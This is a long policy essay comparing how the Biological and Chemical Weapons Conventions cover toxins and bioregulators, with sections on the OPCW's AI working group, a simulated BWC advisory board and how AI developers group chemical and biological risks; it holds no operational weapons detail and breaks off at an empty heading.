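# The gap between the chemical and biological weapons treaties, and what it suggests for governing general-purpose AI

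## What the two treaties ban and what each one checks

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 (BWC) bans weapons made from bacteria, viruses and toxins, and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 (CWC) bans weapons made from toxic chemicals, which include toxins. Both therefore ban toxin weapons, yet for all but two toxins, neither treaty has routine inspections meant to find such weapons.

A toxin is a poisonous substance of natural origin, or a synthetic version of one. Ricin comes from castor beans, and botulinum toxin comes from a bacterium. Toxins do not reproduce, so a chemist can reasonably regard them as chemicals, while a biologist sees them as products of living things. Bioregulators raise the same classification problem. The body makes these chemicals to control functions such as blood pressure or the sense of pain, but they can do harm in excess.

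### Why the biological ban came first

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 covered both chemical and biological weapons but banned only their use, according to *Biological Weapons Convention* by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA). States could still make and store them. When diplomats discussed a fuller ban in the 1960s, many wanted one treaty for both kinds of weapon. In 1968, Britain proposed separate treaties, with the biological one settled first.

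Biological weapons were easier to give up than chemical ones. Military planners thought them slow and unpredictable, whereas the big powers held large stocks of nerve agents and mustard gas and had plans for using them. President Nixon renounced biological weapons for the United States in November 1969. The argument over who should deal with toxins also began before either treaty existed. Nixon's announcement left unclear whether toxins were covered, and some in the US military argued that they were chemicals and could be kept. In February 1970 Nixon renounced toxins too, whether they came from bacteria or from chemical synthesis.

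The Soviet Union dropped its objection to a separate treaty in 1971, and the BWC opened for signature in April 1972. In the preamble, the parties declare that they will keep negotiating on chemical weapons, according to the text reproduced by NTI, a US non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats. Those negotiations took another 21 years. A chemical ban had to cover existing stockpiles and an industry that handles toxic substances every day. Western negotiators saw little value in such a ban without inspections, and Moscow resisted inspections on its territory until the late 1980s.

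The BWC's drafters settled for a treaty with no inspections. In 1992 Russian president Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the Soviet Union had run a biological weapons programme in breach of the treaty.

### How the bans work without a list

Article I of the BWC prohibits states from developing, producing, stockpiling or otherwise acquiring "microbial or other biological agents, or toxins whatever their origin or method of production", as quoted by UNODA. The ban covers types and quantities that have no justification for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes".

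Article II of the CWC defines a toxic chemical as any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its "chemical action on life processes". Its origin and method of production make no difference here either. A toxic chemical counts as a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and "the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". These quotations are from the text published by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements the treaty.

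Lawyers call this rule the general purpose criterion. It bans an agent unless someone holds it for a permitted purpose, in types and quantities that fit that purpose. An official applying it first checks whether the treaty covers the substance, which under the CWC depends on whether it can harm people or animals chemically. The official then checks whether the purpose is permitted. The CWC permits industrial, agricultural, research, medical and other peaceful uses, protection against chemical weapons, military uses that do not depend on toxicity, and law enforcement. Finally, the official checks whether the type and amount fit the stated purpose. A hospital laboratory could justify holding a few milligrams of a toxin for medical research, but not a drum of it. A substance that fails the second or third check is legally a weapon, even if nobody has put it into a shell.

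The CWC's ban can cover even chlorine, which purifies drinking water all over the world and is on none of the treaty's lists of chemicals. OPCW investigators treated its use in Syria as the use of a chemical weapon because the purpose had changed.

Neither definition depends on a list, so both cover agents that nobody has yet invented. For example, CWC members added the Novichok nerve agents to a list only in 2019, the year after the poisoning of Sergei Skripal in Salisbury, but holding them as weapons had been illegal since the treaty took effect in 1997.

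The two definitions differ slightly. The CWC's covers only harm to humans or animals, so it excludes herbicides, as India's national authority for the treaty (NACWC) points out in *Fundamental Provisions*. Article I of the BWC has no such limit. Unlike the BWC, the CWC also names law enforcement as a permitted purpose. A state would find it easier to justify a stock of an incapacitating bioregulator under the CWC.

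### What the OPCW inspects

The CWC has an inspectorate, the OPCW, which is based in The Hague and employs roughly 500 people. Each new member has 30 days to submit its first declarations, according to NACWC's *Information About the Convention*. Members must declare any chemical weapons and the plants that made them, then destroy the weapons while inspectors watch. The United States, the last state with a declared stockpile, finished destroying its weapons in 2023.

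Members also declare parts of their civilian chemical industry every year, using three lists of chemicals called schedules. The schedules guide routine verification but do not define what the treaty bans; Article II describes the listed chemicals as those "identified for the application of verification measures". Schedule 1 has the tightest controls. Its criteria, which the OPCW (2019) sets out in its handbook on the schedules, include whether anyone has developed or used the chemical as a weapon, and whether it otherwise poses a high risk to the treaty's aims. Schedule 1 includes sarin, ricin and saxitoxin, a poison found in some shellfish. Ricin and saxitoxin are the only toxins on any of the three lists. Schedule 2 covers chemicals with modest commercial uses, and Schedule 3 covers those that industry makes in bulk.

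Inspectors also visit plants that make no scheduled chemicals. Under Part IX of the treaty's Verification Annex, a member must declare any site that produced "by synthesis" more than 200 tonnes of unscheduled organic chemicals in a year. For a plant making an organic chemical that contains phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine, the threshold is 30 tonnes. The OPCW selects some of the larger sites for inspection each year, because a plant that can make pesticides may also be able to make nerve agents, even if its current products are harmless. Of the treaty's checks, these come closest to matching the breadth of its ban. But the thresholds suit bulk chemistry, and members have long disputed whether "synthesis" includes production in living cells.

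Any member of the chemical weapons treaty can demand a challenge inspection, at short notice and anywhere on another member's territory, to settle suspicions that routine visits cannot. No member asked for one in the treaty's first 25 years.

### What stands behind the BWC

The BWC has 189 parties and no inspectors. *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation* (Smith, Brockmann and Bromley, 2026), by three researchers at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, describes how the treaty operates instead. Each government passes its own laws, oversees its own laboratories and controls its own exports. Governments then tell one another about this in annual reports known as confidence-building measures. The parties created these reports at review conferences, which they hold about every five years, and the treaty text does not require states to file them. James Giordano of the US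 National Defense University notes in *Biotechnologies and the Treaty Gap* (2025) that the quality of the reports and the number of states taking part vary.

A party to the Biological Weapons Convention that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations or take a complaint to the UN Security Council, where the accused state or one of its allies may have a veto. Russia made the first such complaint in 2022, about laboratories in Ukraine, and the Council declined to open an investigation.

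The treaty's nearest thing to a secretariat is its Implementation Support Unit. It began in 2006 with three staff and has a fourth post until 2027, according to the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025). The unit collects the annual reports and organises meetings, but it has no mandate to check whether the reports are true.

States spent the second half of the 1990s negotiating a legally binding protocol to add verification to the biological weapons treaty, through declarations and visits to facilities. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would put biodefence work and trade secrets at risk, and the negotiations stopped. Verification was largely off the agenda for the next two decades.

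Verification returned to the agenda in 2022, when the Ninth Review Conference made it one of seven topics for a working group on strengthening the BWC. The group decides by consensus, so a single state can block the whole result. A session in December 2025 that might have finished the work ended without a final report, and the talks continued into 2026. Richard Guthrie, who has reported on BWC meetings since 2006, writes in CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) that on the first day of the August 2026 session, delegations publicly refused some of the wording they had accepted in private, and the chair sent everyone home early. The talks then improved, and by the end of August negotiators had agreed 93.5 per cent of the text formally or informally, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026).

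That percentage somewhat overstates the progress, because agreement on any one paragraph lapses if the whole report fails, and the open points include some of the hardest. The United States has questioned the phrase "legally-binding" in the passages on verification. Exporting and importing countries still disagree over the right to refuse sales of biological materials and equipment, an issue that NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes as deeply contested. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, told delegates in August that he was optimistic, but that without a deal "the whole process risks imploding". The group's last session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026, and a review conference follows in 2027.

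Even a deal would not create an inspectorate. The October 2025 draft, which negotiators have since revised, would raise the support unit to seven staff and set up another working group to develop verification measures. That group would report to the review conference after next, due in 2032, unless states called a special conference sooner. In August, delegations agreed on part of what the group would discuss. An unofficial United Nations transcript of the session records a Dutch compromise that follows the structure of Article I, with one paragraph on agents and toxins and their quantities, so toxins would at least be on the group's agenda.

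Still, the BWC is not a failure. Guthrie points out that biological weapons have not spread widely, although many observers since the 1970s have predicted that they would, and gives the treaty a major part of the credit. Even without inspectors, a ban can work through shame and law, but it cannot show that a particular state is complying.

### Five agents compared

The table applies both treaties to five agents, running from a plainly chemical weapon to a plainly biological one.

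| Agent | What it is | Which treaty bans it as a weapon | Does a CWC schedule name it? | Does routine inspection aim to reach it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarin | Synthetic nerve agent | CWC | Yes, Schedule 1 | Yes |
| Ricin | Toxin from a plant | Both | Yes, Schedule 1 | Yes, with exemptions for small-scale research |
| Botulinum toxin | Toxin from a bacterium | Both | No | No |
| Substance P | Bioregulator that helps to carry pain signals | Both, though the BWC does not name bioregulators | No | No |
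| Poliovirus | Virus | BWC | No | No |

Substance P is the least certain entry. The CWC plainly covers it, as a chemical that can harm people. The BWC defines neither "toxin" nor "biological agent", so its coverage of substance P rests on the broad reading that review conferences have given Article I. In principle, the CWC's rules for unlisted organic chemicals might also apply to a factory that synthesised it, but only at tens of tonnes a year, an implausibly large amount for a substance that the body uses in traces.

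Botulinum toxin is among the most poisonous substances known, and Iraq produced it for weapons before 1991, yet it is not on any schedule. Ricin is on the strictest schedule, though it is far less potent. Both treaties ban both toxins in the same words, so the bans themselves cannot explain the difference.

A legal gap is a case that no rule covers. An implementation gap is a case where a rule applies but no body monitors or enforces it in practice. Botulinum toxin, substance P and poliovirus all fall into an implementation gap. Giordano describes the same mismatch across biotechnology between what the treaties "prohibit in principle" and what they can oversee in practice.

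Poliovirus is a useful control because only the BWC applies to it. Its verification gap exists because the BWC has no inspectors, and coordination between the two treaties would not close it. Both treaties cover the substances in the two rows above, and some specialists argue that each treaty's officials leave these substances to the other. That overlap can explain at most part of their gaps.

Legal gaps are harder to find. Giordano's best candidate is what comes before any agent exists, such as data, design software and automated experiments, which the BWC's text doesn't mention. Even that is debatable, since Article I forbids states to "develop" prohibited agents as well as make them. The distinction matters because a legal gap needs a new rule, whereas the rule covering botulinum toxin has been in force since 1975 but no one has the authority and budget to check compliance.

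## How toxins, bioregulators and synthetic biology escape scrutiny

Toxins fall under two bans, but in 2008 Julian Perry Robinson, a British specialist in chemical and biological weapons at the University of Sussex, argued that they were getting less and less attention. He made the case in the *CBW Conventions Bulletin*, a quarterly he edited with the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, according to the Meselson Archive's *CBW Bulletin*.

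Perry Robinson argued that the people who run each treaty can give up responsibility for anything the other treaty also covers. If both groups do so, nobody is responsible for it, and the overlap "risks becoming a gulf into which things disappear". *Lost in the Gap* (2023), by Michael Crowley and Malcolm Dando of Bradford University, quotes the passage. Perry Robinson wrote only that this appeared to be happening to toxins. Proving it would require records of officials turning away a toxin question because it belonged to the other treaty, and the passage includes none.

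Crowley and Dando developed the argument in a 2022 book, *Toxin and Bioregulator Weapons*. That year, Crowley told CWC members that the apparent double protection "masks a dangerous regulatory gap" (*Statement by Dr Michael Crowley, University of Bradford*, 2022). Crowley and Dando attribute the gap to buck-passing, ambiguous treaty wording and governments that do not carry out what they signed. Because both bans apply, most of what they describe is a gap in implementation.

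Much of the evidence concerns research whose purpose outsiders cannot judge. For example, a US biodefence centre set up in 2004 planned work on bioregulators. The United States publishes more about such work than most countries, but not enough for outsiders to tell what all of it is for. The CWC requires members to report on their protective programmes each year, whereas the BWC only encourages them to.

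Their most telling example comes from India, where scientists connected with the Defence Research and Development Organisation wrote in 2018 that the BWC had banned most disease-causing agents, so India should look for new natural ones in plants, for "self-defense". The premise was wrong, because the BWC bans toxin weapons whatever their source. This is the sort of mistake one would expect if nobody were responsible for explaining the treaty's rules on toxins, though the Indian paper doesn't show officials passing a problem to one another.

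### Syria's ricin and the Moscow theatre siege

Syria joined the CWC in 2013, under pressure after a nerve-agent attack on its own population. Its first declaration gave too little information about its work on toxins. Other members questioned the declaration, and in April 2014 the OPCW's director-general set up a team to examine it. Syria then added a ricin plant to its declaration as a chemical weapons production facility. It said it had disposed of all the ricin before the treaty took effect for Syria, so inspectors had no stock to count. In July 2018 the OPCW reported that it had verified the destruction of all the production facilities Syria had declared.

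Syria also said the ricin was for medical purposes such as cancer research. Crowley and Dando point out that this conflicts with its declaration of a weapons plant, because the CWC's definition of such a plant excludes a small facility that makes Schedule 1 chemicals for permitted purposes. They consider the question still open.

The Syrian ricin case shows a weakness inside the CWC, because inspectors start from what a government declares and cannot measure what it says it has already destroyed. It is poor evidence of a gap between the CWC and the BWC, since ricin is on Schedule 1 and the OPCW pursued it. Syria had signed the BWC but not ratified it, so the OPCW had no other officials to leave the problem to. An unscheduled toxin would have been a harder test, since a small medical plant making one would not have to be declared.

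In October 2002, Chechen fighters took about 900 people hostage in a Moscow theatre. Russian security forces ended the siege with an aerosolised mixture of two anaesthetics, which killed 125 hostages, according to *Preventing chemical weapons as sciences converge* (Crowley, Shang and Dando, 2018). Russia maintains that the CWC does not regulate such use by law enforcement.

The dispute is over the wording of the CWC's exemption for "law enforcement including domestic riot control purposes". On a narrow reading, police may use only riot control agents such as tear gas, whose effects wear off soon after exposure. On a broad reading, the word "including" permits other chemicals if their types and quantities fit the purpose. Britain took the narrow view in a 1992 statement to Parliament, but a 2009 statement suggested the broader one, according to the Royal Society's *The Chemical Weapons Convention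 and convergent trends in science and technology* (2013), which summarises a seminar at OPCW headquarters.

The difference matters well beyond hostage rescues. Ralf Trapp, a disarmament consultant who had held senior posts at the OPCW, explained in *Advances in Science and Technology and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2008) that if an inspector found a new incapacitating weapon in development or storage, the government could reply that it was for the police.

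In 2021 the CWC's members voted to adopt an understanding that the treaty prohibits law enforcement from using aerosolised chemicals that act on the central nervous system. The United States had renounced such weapons in 2013 and repeated that position in November 2021. Russia, which was responsible for the only confirmed large-scale use, rejected the understanding as illegitimate.

The dispute over the drugs used in Moscow concerns only the CWC, because they were synthetic anaesthetics, neither toxins nor bioregulators, and so fell outside the BWC. A gap between the treaties could open if a police force adopted a bioregulator, because only the CWC expressly exempts law enforcement and neither treaty explains how the two rules fit together. Crowley and Dando report whistleblowers' claims that Soviet scientists explored bioregulator weapons in the 1980s, but say no evidence has emerged that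 such weapons were developed or used.

### Why the lists are hard to extend

Neither case gives much support to Perry Robinson's explanation. The better evidence that toxins escape scrutiny is that routine monitoring misses nearly all of them. Trapp offered a different reason for this in 2008, which was that the CWC's three schedules had no good place for new toxins and bioregulators, even if officials wanted to monitor them.

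Schedule 1's strict controls are workable because the chemicals on it have very few legitimate uses. Many newly discovered biological compounds are potential medicines, and listing them there would severely hamper their development. Doctors use botulinum toxin, for example, to treat muscle spasms (US National Research Council, *Life Sciences and Related Fields*, 2011), and it is also a common cosmetic treatment. Listing saxitoxin has already caused such problems. Laboratories need tiny amounts to test shellfish for poison, but the CWC required 30 days' notice before any Schedule 1 chemical crossed a border. Members had to change the rule in 1999 so that medical and diagnostic shipments of up to 5 milligrams could travel without the wait.

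Schedules 2 and 3 restrict commerce less, but Trapp thought that listing toxins there might be meaningless. Members only have to declare production of a Schedule 3 chemical above 30 tonnes a year, and of most Schedule 2 chemicals above 100 kilograms or a tonne, so many of the new compounds would "simply fall through the net". States could negotiate a lower threshold, as they did when they set one kilogram for BZ, an incapacitating agent on Schedule 2, but even a kilogram is an enormous quantity of the most poisonous toxins.

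If members don't update the schedules, verification will stay focused on past weapons. Trapp proposed inspecting more of the plants that make unscheduled organic chemicals, with better information, better site selection and more expert inspectors. He also wanted national laws to enforce the general purpose criterion itself, so that nobody would mistake the schedules for the full extent of the ban. Some developing countries resisted the extra inspections, which they saw as an attempt to control their access to chemical technology and shift the burden of verification onto them.

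### What counts as "synthesis"

Only production "by synthesis" counts towards the 200-tonne threshold for declaring plants that make unscheduled chemicals, and it is unclear whether that includes production with microbes or enzymes.

When negotiators worked on the Chemical Weapons Convention in the late 1980s, they were thinking mainly of the processes used to make nerve and blister agents, although industry was already making many chemicals biologically. Some member states have since read the treaty's term "synthesis" as excluding biotechnology, so a plant that makes chemicals biologically may be declared in one country but not in another.

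The OPCW asked a working group of scientists, which sat from 2011 to 2014, what "synthesis" should cover. In the OPCW's *Convergence of Chemistry and Biology* (2014), the group answered that it should cover any process designed to form a chemical substance, but accepted that exemptions might make sense for some plants, such as breweries and biofuel producers. The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board had already endorsed this interpretation in 2012.

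The group uses "convergence" to mean the growing use of biology to make chemicals and of chemistry to make biological material. In one of its examples, researchers at the University of California moved genes from the artemisia plant into yeast, which then produced an ingredient for a malaria drug that is hard to make by ordinary chemistry. The group thought it at least conceivable that someone could misuse such methods to make toxins. Scientists had also used chemistry to build viruses from synthetic DNA, starting with poliovirus in 2002 and later including the 1918 influenza strain.

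The group expected biological processes to account for about 10 per cent of chemical production by 2020. In a chapter of *Preventing Chemical Weapons* (2018), Trapp called that forecast perhaps optimistic, because cheap oil had made the older methods more competitive. Still, bio-based products made up about 6 per cent of the European Union's chemical products in 2013, and nearly 39 per cent of Denmark's. If plants that use biological processes do not count, a growing part of the industry is outside the inspection system.

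Settling the definition would still not bring toxins into that system, because the 200-tonne threshold is too high. The group noted that some toxins can kill an adult in microgram doses. Participants in the Royal Society seminar likewise said that the thresholds miss output measured in kilograms, and traced them to the technology of the 1940s. With a broader definition, the OPCW would mainly learn where large biological plants are and whether their owners could convert them. The group asked the OPCW's staff to study how feasible conversion would be.

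Governments have been slow to act on the scientists' answer. In 2018 Crowley and colleagues wrote that member states had yet to agree on how to treat biological production. Four years later Crowley was still asking them to consider changing the rules for unscheduled plants, and the review conference of May 2023 closed without an agreed final document. It is hard to blame this delay on officials leaving the matter to the BWC, because the OPCW's own advisers answered the question and the member states did not adopt their answer.

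### How serious the threat is

The scientists who wanted the wider definition nonetheless rated the threat that someone would misuse chemical synthesis to make toxins or bioregulators as low at the time, because of practical limits on scale and complexity. They saw no advantage in making classical chemical weapons by biological means. Building a virus still took skills that few laboratories had. The group also complained that much of the writing on the subject dealt with what was theoretically possible, and recalled that genetic engineering had caused similar worries in its early days.

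Commentators had worried most about peptides, the short chains of amino acids that make up the largest group of bioregulators. The OPCW group thought some commentators might have overstated the danger, because the body breaks peptides down quickly and absorbs most of them poorly, and they are expensive to manufacture. The National Research Council had listed similar obstacles in 2011, though it expected advances in several fields to reduce them.

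Past forecasts support some scepticism. In 2008 Trapp worried about microreactors, very small units for making chemicals. Ten years later he wrote that specialists had overestimated how much microreactors and 3D printing would affect arms control. The organisers of the Swiss conference series Spiez CONVERGENCE, which has brought scientists, companies and arms control officials together since 2014, came to a similar view of 3D printing in *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective* (2022).

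But the "low" rating is now twelve years old and is best read as a judgement about 2014. The group itself wanted the question reviewed about every five years. To show how fast the field has moved, the Spiez organisers cite a Swiss laboratory that in 2020 had a working copy of the COVID-19 virus 33 days after its genetic sequence appeared in a public database.

The OPCW has since returned to toxins. Its advisory board set up a working group on the analysis of biotoxins, which published its final report in 2023 (OPCW, 2023). One subgroup mapped what the organisation would need to investigate an alleged toxin attack, from arriving at the scene to reporting to the director-general (OPCW, 2022). The board later repeated the group's first recommendation, to collect and share information on diagnosing and treating toxin casualties (OPCW, 2025).

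This work counts against the strongest version of Perry Robinson's claim, because the OPCW has not left toxins to the BWC. But the work concerns what happens after an attack, and would not help an inspector find a toxin weapon before anyone used it.

### Proposed remedies

The most ambitious proposal came from Jonathan Tucker, an American specialist in chemical and biological weapons. In *The convergence of biology and chemistry*, Tucker (2010) wanted the CWC's checks to cover natural peptides and related molecules, whether chemists or microbes made them. He also wanted more industry inspections in each country every year, and a panel to study whether biotechnology could produce classical chemical weapons at a reasonable cost. He expected political resistance but thought it short-sighted to wait until a determined cheat exploited the gap. The OPCW's working group later studied the production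 question, and its findings made the problem look less urgent than Tucker had feared.

Trapp doubted that the CWC could extend verification into biology without meeting some of the difficulties that caused the BWC protocol to fail in 2001. Inspectors looking for peptides would have to enter drug companies and biodefence laboratories, and the United States had objected to such visits before. Trapp advised the 2008 review conference not to aim too high, even though the OPCW already had inspectors.

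Joint scientific advice would require less of governments. An OPCW advisory panel concluded in 2011 that the convergence of chemistry and biology does not by itself merge the treaties, but that joint technical reviews could help both. The convergence working group brought together experts on the two treaties and recommended that they stay in regular contact. One obstacle is that the BWC has no counterpart to the OPCW's science board. In August 2025 the chair of the BWC talks presented a plan for one, based on comparable elements of the OPCW's, according to CBW Events' *The closure of the Sixth Session and some reflections* (2025). UNU-CRIS, a research institute of the United Nations University, suggests that the Spiez meetings could support such a body. Better advice would make it harder for those working on either treaty to overlook toxins, but the OPCW's experience with "synthesis" suggests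 that governments can fail to act on good advice for years.

Some useful controls on synthetic biology lie outside both treaties' inspection rules. A company that sells made-to-order DNA is doing chemistry, but its product may encode a virus or a toxin. DNA is not itself a toxic chemical, and the BWC has no inspectors. *The Biological Weapons Convention in the Age of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2026) recommends that governments harmonise their controls on synthetic DNA and RNA, and that the BWC's members start an initiative on best practice for screening.

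Shared national offices address Perry Robinson's worry most directly. Every CWC member must have a national authority to carry out the treaty, and Trapp noted in 2008 that some countries were combining theirs with the office responsible for the BWC. An official responsible for both treaties cannot assume that someone else is handling toxins, and a government can make this change without waiting for consensus among the members of either treaty. Trapp gave no evidence on whether the combined offices monitor toxins better. They would mainly help control companies, universities and criminals, and would do little to stop a government that wanted toxin weapons.

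## How the two treaty systems handle AI in chemistry and biology

An AI model that designs proteins can help a laboratory search for a new medicine, but in principle someone could also use it to search for a poison. This misuse would concern both treaties, because both cover toxins and some toxins, such as ricin and botulinum toxin, are proteins. A general-purpose chatbot may get questions about anything either treaty covers, from nerve agents to viruses.

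Neither treaty mentions software, and an AI model is not itself a weapon under either, but because of the general purpose criterion their bans still cover its misuse. A state that used a model to develop a toxin weapon would break its promise never to develop one, just as it would if its chemists had worked without AI. The CWC also forbids members to help anyone else do prohibited work, and both treaties require governments to stop people on their territory from doing it.

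The CWC plainly covers a poisonous protein with no natural counterpart, but the BWC's coverage is less certain. The BWC's parties agreed in 1986 that "toxins" include synthetic analogues of natural ones. A government would have to argue that a wholly new molecule counts as an analogue, or as one of the "other biological agents" in Article I. That argument would probably succeed, but the OPCW has the firmer legal claim to AI-designed toxins.

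In practice, nobody inspects software companies under either treaty. Each system has so far responded to AI mostly by asking scientists for advice.

### The OPCW's working group on AI

In October 2024 the OPCW and Morocco held a conference in Rabat on what AI means for the CWC, with 190 participants from 46 member states. The OPCW's director-general had already decided to set up a working group on the subject. The group began in January 2025 and had a year to finish. Most of its 15 members came from universities and companies, including one from Google DeepMind. The group's final report, the OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), came out in March 2026.

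The remit listed six technical areas:

- planning how to synthesise chemicals
- automated and remote laboratories
- the quality and protection of data
- predicting the properties of molecules
- combining readings from several sensors
- simulation and training

The group also had to consider how to recognise misuse, which AI tools the OPCW could use itself, and which existing safeguards might help. Biology was not one of the six areas.

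The group's main worry was that AI is making expertise less of a barrier. Making a highly toxic chemical has always taken practical knowledge gained by troubleshooting in a laboratory, and software that plans syntheses can now do part of that thinking. The report also discusses cloud laboratories, where customers send instructions over the internet and robots carry out the experiments. The US research organisation RAND has identified 15 organisations that run them. Customers don't need to buy chemicals or equipment, so a government that watches for suspicious purchases may miss some of their activity.

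The report's best-known example is from 2022, when researchers used a commercial drug-discovery model to generate tens of thousands of molecules that it predicted would be very toxic, including some related to known chemical weapons. The researchers didn't make any of the molecules. The study showed how easily such a tool can be repurposed, but turning a predicted molecule into a weapon would still take much more work.

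The group acknowledged that the OPCW has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI, so its recommendations rely on persuasion. It wanted OPCW staff to keep a list of companies that supply synthesis-planning software, paying special attention to tools that don't require an identity check. Staff would also make these companies aware of the treaty. The group also recommended forming partnerships with AI developers and scientific journals, and giving national authorities a list of warning signs, such as unusual query patterns.

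Half of the 16 recommendations concern the OPCW's own use of AI. About 90 states submit declarations, nearly a third of them in non-standard formats, including handwritten pages, that staff have to enter by hand. A declaration can be half a page long or more than 2,000 pages. An AI system could make the declarations searchable and flag cases where one country's declared exports don't match another's imports. It would do little for most toxins, though, because states don't have to declare them.

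The report has very little on toxins, though the group cites an earlier OPCW proposal for a network of toxin laboratories as a model for sharing AI skills between countries. The group also describes AI that predicts protein structures as a development from "beyond the chemical domain". This description is odd because the work had just won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry, and ricin, a protein, is on the CWC's strictest schedule. But the remark is an aside, and the group was not ruling on the OPCW's responsibilities.

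The report names the BWC once, in a passage on teaching scientists about the misuse of research. That passage cites an article, co-written by Malcolm Dando, about teaching this with cartoons. The invited speakers included someone from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) but nobody from the BWC's support unit. Inviting the IAEA made practical sense because it already uses AI to process reports from governments.

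The group did learn from biology when it looked at safeguards. It discussed a proposal to test biological AI models for dangerous capabilities before release, and thought suppliers of chemistry software could do something similar.

### The Trieste trial and the missing BWC body

The BWC has no scientific advisory board, so in February 2024 a group of scientists simulated one. The InterAcademy Partnership, a network of 150 science academies, worked with the US National Academies to invite 38 participants from 32 countries to Trieste, Italy. For two days they acted as if they were advising the treaty's members on AI. They had no official standing and made no formal recommendations.

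Protein design stood out in the discussions reported in the InterAcademy Partnership's *Science and Technology Advisory Mechanism for the Biological Weapons Convention*. Participants saw its "immediate relevance to the BWC", because someone might use it to design toxins or infectious proteins. They thought the members would benefit from a temporary working group on the subject, and suggested that it include experts in virology, microbiology, biochemistry and AI.

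They also took a fairly measured view of the danger. AI tools produce digital designs, and turning one into a biological material takes a laboratory, equipment and skilled people. Nobody had reported an attempt to develop a biological weapon with AI. Some participants worried that excitement over AI would distract from more probable biological threats. They also saw a general difficulty for arms control, because it is harder to tell what biological research is for when it is combined with a general tool such as AI than it is to recognise a missile part.

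The participants' point that protein-design tools did not scale up to anything as complex as a virus is now out of date. According to CBW Events, the chair of the BWC talks told delegates in August 2026 about recent reports of AI designing viruses not previously seen in nature.

The BWC still had no permanent scientific body at the start of December 2026. The draft under negotiation would create one, made up of a review group open to experts from every member state and a small committee to write its reports. In August, delegations agreed that the body would report to members every year and could set up temporary working groups, which the Trieste participants had wanted for protein design. They had not settled what should happen if an expert hid a conflict of interest. Only the United States had not accepted a compromise on how the choice of experts should reflect geography and gender.

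The advisory body is also tied to a second proposed body, which would promote international cooperation in biology. Negotiators have been making the two texts mirror each other, so a dispute over one could delay both. The chair wants parts of the package ready for the 2027 review conference to put into effect immediately, since the next opportunity might not come until 2032.

### Whether anyone is assessing AI-designed toxins

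The two groups duplicated some work. Both discussed automated laboratories, unreliable data and the gap between countries with strong and weak AI expertise. Both also thought AI could help read governments' reports, which for the BWC are its annual confidence-building measures. The OPCW group stressed that automation reduces the need for human skill, while the Trieste participants pointed out that robotic laboratories need engineers and programmers. Both effects are plausible, and a joint study could have examined which matters more for someone trying to make a toxin.

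The two systems have also cooperated, mainly on procedure. The BWC draft is partly modelled on the OPCW's science board, which was discussed again in August 2026 at a Geneva meeting organised by the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) and the BWC's support unit. Participants heard that the board's 25 members serve as individuals, not as government representatives, and that recording disagreements openly can be more useful than smoothing them over (UNIDIR, 2026).

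Individual scientists move easily between the two fields. Cédric Invernizzi of Spiez Laboratory in Switzerland, a vice-chair at Trieste, co-wrote the 2022 drug-discovery study that the OPCW group cites. An opening briefing at Trieste also used highly toxic chemicals as an example of what AI can predict.

However, neither group studied AI-designed toxins in any depth. The Trieste participants identified the problem but had no power to follow it up, and two years later the OPCW group barely touched on it. This resembles the gulf that Perry Robinson described, but there is little sign of the cause he suspected, since nobody in the OPCW group wrote that toxins were the BWC's responsibility. The group had a chemistry remit, mostly technical members and only a year, which is enough to explain the omission. The BWC had no official body that could have taken up the question or declined it.

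Researchers at independent institutes have been freer to study combinations of technologies. In *Bio Plus X* (2019), Kolja Brockmann, Sibylle Bauer and Vincent Boulanin of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) examined the combination of biology with AI, robotics and 3D printing. They concluded that existing controls did not deal adequately with such combinations. In 2025, Brockmann and two other SIPRI colleagues published a paper on cloud laboratories that considers chemical and biological weapons together. They noted that these laboratories can transfer know-how as well as physical materials, which complicates export controls. This research supports the view that the two fields should be considered together, but it does not show that officials under one treaty have been leaving AI to the other.

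### How AI developers and state institutes divide the risks

AI companies mostly put chemical and biological weapons in the same category. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, deals with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats together. OpenAI's April 2025 safety framework had a single category for biological and chemical capabilities. One of its thresholds was whether a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat. The 2025 frameworks of Anthropic and Google DeepMind also grouped chemical and biological weapons with radiological and nuclear ones.

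Government bodies have also grouped chemistry and biology together when assessing AI. In 2024 the UK's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, tested several language models on more than 600 questions in the two fields. The US Department of Homeland Security published a report that year on AI and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

This arrangement suits a company because it has to decide how one chatbot should respond to every kind of question. The company doesn't need to settle whether a toxin is chemical or biological before testing how the chatbot handles questions about it. The treaties, by contrast, are organized by type of weapon, and each system's officials have a mandate for one type.

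A shared category does not guarantee equal attention, though. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said it had run no specific in-house tests for chemical risks because it was prioritizing biological ones. That may have been sensible, since an infectious agent, unlike a chemical, can spread between people. But when one category covers both fields, outsiders learn of a gap in testing for one of them only if the company discloses it.

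Oversight of specialised tools also still separates chemistry from biology. RAND's index, which UNIDIR's August events featured, grades the risks of AI tools for biology, including protein-design software. The OPCW group's recommended list would cover suppliers of synthesis-planning and computational-chemistry software. Protein-design software would clearly belong in RAND's index, but its suppliers might not be on the OPCW group's list, even though the CWC bans any toxin weapon designed with it.

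## Whether the treaty gap is a good guide to governing general-purpose AI

Few writers, if any, have drawn a lesson for AI governance from the toxin gap. Perry Robinson's warning concerned two treaties, and Crowley and Dando mention AI only as one of several fields that interact with research on toxins and bioregulators. The comparison is still worth testing, because general-purpose AI also crosses fields that have separate rules. The term means an AI model that can do many tasks and that companies can build into many products.

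### Who compares the treaties with AI

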